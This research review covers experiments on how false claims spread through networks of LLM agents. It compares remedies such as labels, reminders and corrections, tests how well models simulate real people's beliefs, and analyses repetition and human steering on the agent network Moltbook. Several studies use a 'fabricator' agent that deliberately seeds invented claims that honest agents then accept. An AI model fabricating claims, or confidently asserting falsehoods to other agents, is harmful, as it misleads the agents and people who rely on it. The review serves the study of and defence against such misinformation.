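The Mandela-effect study tested four remedies with Qwen3-8B agents in a fully linked network. The researchers applied the reminder and the labels from the start, but introduced the two corrections only after the fabricator had left:

| Remedy | Final acceptance of false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Labels on official web pages | 83.4% |
| A reminder to judge independently and assess sources | 79.7% |
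| One article refuting the claim | 57.1% |
| A correction sent to every honest agent | 27.8% |

The labels had little chance of working because the real background pages they marked as official never mentioned the invented thing, and so gave agents no evidence against it. Labels showing which articles repeated the same source might help more, since some agents mistook repetition for independent confirmation.

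The refuting article had to compete for a place in the search results, since each search returned only three articles and by then the fabricator had published five and the honest agents up to 25. The correction sent to every agent avoided this problem. It said flatly that a review had found the claim to be false, so in this case firm wording supported the truth. Testing a hedged correction would have shown whether the firmness mattered. Because the simulations included no true claims, it is also unclear whether agents would have accepted a mistaken correction just as readily.

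None of these experiments tested removing a false claim from agents' memories after it had spread. Doing so would probably achieve little in this network while the articles stayed online. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the evidence and source behind each change of belief, and blocking weakly supported changes. An agent could, in principle, use such a record to find that its two sources for Project Bindweed were not independent.

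A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable worked better in the debates that Becker and colleagues ran. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning significantly raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points when the agents voted and 28 when they decided by consensus. It caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy when the passage was true, which makes it the best tested of these remedies. It may have helped more than the reminder in the Mandela-effect study because agents could fall back on what they already knew, whereas they knew nothing about products that don't exist. Adding an agent to list unsupported claims before the vote never improved accuracy, perhaps because the others had already stated their answers.

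Prompts about accuracy also had modest benefits in *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea, 2025). Groups of four agents, all playing Democrats or all playing Republicans, judged true and false political news, and their accuracy fell after discussion. In the Democratic groups, a prompt to consider accuracy raised final accuracy from 60% to 66% with GPT-3.5, from 44% to 50% with Llama 3 and from 40% to 52% with Qwen 2.5. Mixed groups of Democrats and Republicans reached 67%, 54% and 49% with the same models. Even with these remedies, two of the three models did little better than guessing. The scores combine true and false news, so they don't show whether agents rejected more false stories or accepted more true ones.

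Instructions can also preserve some hedges. Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and leave the certainty unchanged. Together, the instructions reduced the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the share of news versions from 64.3% to 41.9%. With the instruction about certainty added, models raised certainty about as often as they lowered it. In a network, that might stop claims from becoming steadily firmer, though many individual messages would still misstate the certainty. None of these experiments tested calibration training, which helped in Zhu's small debates.

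Hu, He and colleagues built a program to counter misleading arrangements of true posts. It checks whether any single post directly supports the suggested conclusion and, if none does, warns the agent, which can then answer "uncertain". The program raised the accuracy of four models' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The best accuracy with the program was 77%, but an agent that accepted nothing would have been right 66% of the time, because 158 of the 238 test claims were rumours. The program also found no directly supporting post in 61% of the feeds built around true statements, so its warnings probably discouraged agents from accepting many true statements as well.

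## Whether the simulations match people and deployed agents

A warning or correction that works on simulated agents will help people only if people respond to evidence and to one another in much the same way. Several studies have compared simulated people with real ones, and others have observed deployed AI agents.

### Simulated answers and real surveys

*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* compares simulated people with real participants in three online surveys about false claims. The surveys covered public health (486 Americans), climate change (377 Americans) and politics during the pandemic (708 South Koreans). Participants said whether they believed claims such as "Vaccinated individuals emit Bluetooth signals" and whether they would share them. They also described their background, their attitudes and the people they talk to. The researchers gave each person's profile to several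 models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and asked each model to answer as that person.

Averaged over the models, the simulated beliefs had a rank correlation of 0.24 to 0.32 with the real ones, depending on the survey. For sharing, the correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. The simulated answers were also much more orderly than the real ones:

| | Public health | Climate | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
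| Correlation between believing and sharing, people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between believing and sharing, simulated | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Variation in belief explained by the profile, people | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| Variation in belief explained by the profile, simulated | 83% | 76% | 74% |

Some of this regularity comes from the analysis, because the researchers averaged the answers of all the models before calculating these figures. Averaging removes random variation that a real person's answers still contain, but this probably can't account for gaps this large.

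The close link between believing and sharing in the simulations matters for cascades. On average, participants in the climate survey agreed with half of the false claims but were willing to share only 23% of them. People also share things they don't believe. In earlier research that the paper cites, people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate. If simulated people share almost exactly what they believe, they won't pass on a claim they find funny but false, and they may too readily share claims that real people would believe but keep to themselves.

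The models also gave too little weight to social ties. In all three surveys, participants' real beliefs and sharing were harder to predict without information about their contacts, such as how many they had or whether those contacts knew each other. Removing this information made little or no difference to predictions of the simulated answers.

Suppose every adopter of a claim reaches four peers. In one community, where people's close contacts tend to believe such claims, each peer adopts it with probability 0.3. In another community of the same size, the probability is 0.1. Each adopter then produces an average of 1.2 new adopters in the first community and 0.4 in the second, so the claim can keep spreading only in the first. Simulated people who ignore their ties might adopt it with probability 0.2 in both communities, which gives 0.8 new adopters per adopter. That simulation would match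 the average adoption probability but miss the cascade in the first community.

However, the models in this comparison read a description of someone's contacts, not messages from those contacts. Agents in a network might give too little weight to who their friends are and still react too strongly to what their peers write.

### How simulated people change their minds

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested that response directly. They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, using a five-point scale. For each topic, participants then read three Reddit comments and gave their opinion again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, simulated every participant using the person's starting opinion, familiarity with the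 topic, demographic details and personality scores.

Five of the six models showed no significant overall bias, but their average error for an individual was still 0.64 to 0.82 points. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, was biased and had an average error of 0.90. Many participants didn't change their opinion, so a program that repeated everyone's starting opinion might also have had a fairly small error. The smaller errors are therefore weak evidence that a model can predict how people respond to comments.

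The simulated people changed their opinions more often than the real people, but in smaller steps. Suppose everyone starts at "disagree", and in each round 10% of the real people who still disagree jump two points to "agree", while each simulated person has a 20% chance of moving up one point. The average shift in the first round is the same for both groups, but after three rounds 27% of the real people agree, compared with 10% of the simulated ones. The gap nearly closes only after ten rounds (65% and 62%). A simulation could therefore predict the final size of a cascade about right but its speed badly wrong.

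The frequent changes also suggest that simulated people hold their opinions less firmly than real ones. This fits the finding by Feng, Hitz and colleagues that models generally need fewer endorsements than people do. An overconfident agent might therefore persuade simulated people more easily than real ones.

The models could not predict which comments participants would find convincing. The average rank correlation between a model's ranking and that of the person it was simulating was between −0.04 and 0.02. Participants often disagreed with each other too, so even a good simulation might not have scored much higher. But the models tended to rank the same comments highly whichever person they were simulating. If a model ranks firm comments as more convincing, that is little evidence that a particular person would.

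The phrasing of a statement affected some models more than it affected people. In simulations with Gemini 3 Flash, support for a basic income fell by 0.54 points when the statement under discussion favoured one, but by only 0.05 when it opposed one. People's support fell by similar amounts in both cases (0.43 and 0.36). Experiments that pair a claim with its opposite need to allow for this effect of phrasing.

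All these results depend on the models being given each person's starting opinion. When the models had to infer the starting opinions from the rest of the profile, they produced too few strong ones, and all six then failed to predict the final opinions. In a simulation of many rounds, every round after the first starts from simulated opinions. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors could therefore build up from round to round, which they call *simulation drift*, but they tested only one round.

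### Drift towards accurate answers

In an early experiment, Chuang and colleagues gave ten GPT-3.5 agents different personas and a strong initial belief that global warming is a hoax. After 100 exchanges, the agents' average opinion was −1.3 on a scale from −2 to 2, so most of them rejected the idea. Such agents are poor stand-ins for people who deny climate change for years. Tests with GPT-4 and the open model Vicuna showed similar trends.

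This drift may come partly from a tendency to reject whatever statement is under discussion. When the statement was that global warming is real and all ten agents began by strongly denying it, they moved only from −2 to −1.2.

Chuang's team kept opinions apart by instructing agents to believe only information that supported their existing views. For true statements, the standard deviation of the final opinions was 1.52, compared with 0.66 without the instruction. But the agents had started with a standard deviation of 1.49, so many may have followed the instruction and kept their initial opinions. A person who resists evidence may still find some sources or arguments persuasive, which an agent following this instruction can't do.

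The direction of the error probably depends on the claim. Training data contains many refutations of climate denial, so simulated people may give it up too easily. It contains nothing about an invented fitness band, and agents in the Mandela-effect study often accepted that such a band existed. The same simulation could therefore underestimate the spread of a familiar myth and overestimate the spread of a new rumour.

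### Comparisons with real rumours

Simulations have done better when compared with the overall spread of real rumours. In *Large Language Model-driven Multi-Agent Simulation for News Diffusion Under Different Network Structures*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had about 300 GPT-3.5 agents decide whether to pass on fake political news. The best-connected agent received the story first, and every agent that received it could share it once. Extraverted agents and those open to new ideas shared more, as research on people would suggest. This agreement is weak evidence that the agents behave like people, because the prompt described extraverts as sociable and asked agents to decide based on their personality.

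The researchers later ran the simulation on a community from the Higgs dataset, which records Twitter activity around the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. The simulated spread shared some qualitative patterns with real rumours. This is a modest test, because simple contagion models without language can also produce realistic patterns, such as spread that accelerates and then levels off. The Higgs rumours also turned out to be largely true, so the comparison is little help in judging how false claims spread.

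*RumorSphere* (2025) reports a closer, numerical match with real rumour data. On that data, its simulations, which can include millions of agents, averaged 64% less opinion bias than existing models. Tightly connected local communities helped rumours spread quickly, consistent with the experiments where clustering helped borderline claims.

But a simulation can match the overall spread of false beliefs for the wrong reasons. If agents change their minds too easily but share too seldom, the two errors may cancel out. The simulation could then wrongly predict the effect of an intervention that changes only one of these behaviors, such as adding hedges to every message.

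### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

People tend to believe confident speakers, but they also trust them less after a mistake. In mock-jury experiments published in 2007, the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. After an error, a less confident witness could even seem more credible than a confident one.

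This penalty depends on people finding out about the error. In experiments published in 2013 by Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun, confident but inaccurate advisers got low ratings when people knew how accurate they had been. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether they were accurate or not. People were also less interested in buying the record of an adviser who seemed confident. Later work by Tenney's team suggests that the penalty is greater for people who express confidence in words, as text-only agents must, than for those who show it through their manner.

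The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for people when nobody checks a claim before it spreads. If people discover errors quickly and remember who made them, an overassertive speaker should lose influence over time.

Few simulations let agents learn who was wrong. Abedini's team came closest, with trust scores based on questions with known answers. But an operator kept those scores, which reflected only whether an agent had been right, not how confident it had sounded. In the Mandela-effect study, the correction arrived after the fabricator had left, so agents never had to decide whether to trust it again.

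A better test would have the same agent introduce two claims in turn, firmly in some runs and tentatively in others. In half of the runs, before the second claim appeared, the program would reveal that the first was false. If agents behave like the mock jurors, the second claim should spread less from the firm agent than from the tentative one when the first has been revealed as false, and more when it hasn't. The agents would need a memory that records who made each claim and how confidently.

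### Repetition and influence on Moltbook

These differences from people do not matter when researchers want to learn about AI agents themselves. Researchers can study agents already in use, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides millions of their messages.

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked for cascades in the first three weeks of activity by 90,704 agents. They counted a cascade whenever at least two agents used the same phrase of two to five words, and treated the earliest post as the source. They found 10,323 cascades. The sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 2.57, so cascades of a given size were about 370 times as common as cascades ten times larger.

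This definition of spread is loose. Two agents can easily use the same two words without having read each other, and an agent can repeat a phrase to reject the idea. A cascade of phrases therefore does not show that agents changed their beliefs.

Yee and Koh conclude that repeated exposure made agents more likely to use a phrase, but with diminishing returns. Their published estimates don't clearly support this. If exposure is a simple count, the estimates imply a probability of about 1% after one exposure, 3% after five and 9% after ten. The probability rises faster as exposures accumulate, as in the lower part of the S-shaped adoption curves from controlled experiments. But in a second analysis, based on 100 of the cascades, each extra exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption, so it remains unclear how repetition affects these agents.

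A few accounts produced much of the repetition. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in an early period, nearly all on a single day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests that one operator ran them with a script. An agent that counted endorsements would have treated the four accounts as independent peers.

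Most agents had little back-and-forth with each other. When one agent commented on another's post, the second agent returned the comment in only about 1% of cases, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) reviews other research that also found far less reciprocity than on Reddit or Bluesky. Comments could still have an effect without a reply. *MoltGraph* (2026) reports that rapid activity from other agents often followed them.

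In Moltbook's first weeks, its agents seemed to broadcast more than they discussed. Experiments in which one source publishes to many readers may therefore resemble Moltbook more closely than debates in which the same few agents answer each other for several rounds.

### How far humans steered the accounts

Ning Li also tried to identify accounts acting on their own. Moltbook agents run on software called OpenClaw, which typically wakes them every four hours or more to read and post. A human can make an agent post at any time, so irregular gaps between posts may indicate human involvement. To measure irregularity, Li divided the standard deviation of an account's gaps by their average. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores well above 1.

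Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li treats the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The other 29.9% were ambiguous. Li also traced six themes that had attracted wide attention, including claims of consciousness and a religion called Crustafarianism. None started with a clearly autonomous account. On average, 91% of the posts and comments on these themes were top-level posts rather than replies, which suggests that the ideas spread more by broadcast than through conversation.

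The 54.8% figure is only a rough guide. Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours during the study, and a long gap raises the score of even a perfectly regular account. An account with 19 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 would score about 1.5 and count as human-influenced, unless the analysis left out the shutdown. Li's main check on the method is that human-operated accounts returned first when the site reopened. But elsewhere the paper attributes a rise in autonomous activity to automatic accounts resuming before human operators did.

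Other evidence points to extensive human control. Li cites security researchers at Wiz, who found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, and journalists at 404 Media, who found that people could post as any agent. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) could not verify that autonomous agents had written all of the content. If a person dictated a firm post, its tone is not evidence that a model was overconfident, although the agents that read and responded to the post may still have been acting on their own.

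### Why observation can't separate influence from shared training

Even without human steering, agents can write similar things because they have similar training or instructions. Moltbook's instruction file for agents used the phrase "my human", which appeared in 17% of Moltbook content before the shutdown, so agents may not have picked it up from each other. Agents running on the same model could also make the same false claim independently, and Yee and Koh's data don't include which model each agent used.

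Agents also choose where to post. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 Moltbook communities for up to 18 weeks and measured how similar their posts were in meaning. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 communities and less alike in eight. In the communities that converged, long-standing members showed no significant convergence among themselves. But newcomers' first posts already resembled those of the community they joined, with an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen community. Agents whose posts fitted in stayed slightly longer, for 3.7 weeks instead of 3.4.

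The same process could make a belief appear to spread. Suppose 40 of a community's 100 agents accept a false claim. If 20 nonbelievers leave and 20 believers join, the number of believers rises to 60 without any agent changing its mind. An observer who saw only the totals might mistake this turnover for a cascade.

The paper cites a proof by the statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas that observational data generally can't separate contagion from the tendency of similar individuals to connect. Records of who replied to whom don't solve the problem. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) likewise notes that, in its own data, replies show an association between agents but not a cause.

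An experiment on Moltbook could separate the effect of a post from the effects of training, instructions and choice of community. The platform could show the post to a random half of the agents that would normally see it, then probe the beliefs of both halves. The other factors would be about the same in each half, so a difference in belief would have to come from the post and any messages it prompted. Showing a firm version to some agents and a hedged version to others would test assertiveness in the same way.

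### From older models to those in use in late 2026

Many of the network experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, or larger ones from 2025 or earlier. Their lessons about method still apply, such as the need to include true claims and agents that have no contact with peers. The mathematical results hold for any agents that follow the equations. The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over to other models. In the tests by Celebi and colleagues, a supposed expert's false claim misled GPT-4 on most questions but barely affected GPT-5.

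That improvement doesn't mean newer agents resist false claims in general. The expert made claims about questions that GPT-5 could usually answer alone. Even agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 accepted many of the invented claims in the Mandela-effect study. Tests on current models should therefore include claims the models can't check from memory, since wording may have almost no effect on their answers to questions they already know well.

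As models get better at rejecting falsehoods, they become safer agents but may become worse at simulating people who believe those falsehoods. Pohl and colleagues found that larger models within a family generally had smaller errors, but the newest and most capable models weren't always the best. Gemini 3 Flash, a lightweight model, had an average error of 0.64, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5.2.

Memory may also limit which results apply to deployed agents. According to Li, Han and colleagues, Moltbook agents in early 2026 did not appear to have an explicit memory of their own past. An agent with a lasting memory could remember which peers had been confidently wrong and trust them less. It could also repeat a false claim in many other conversations, long after the agent that first made it had gone.
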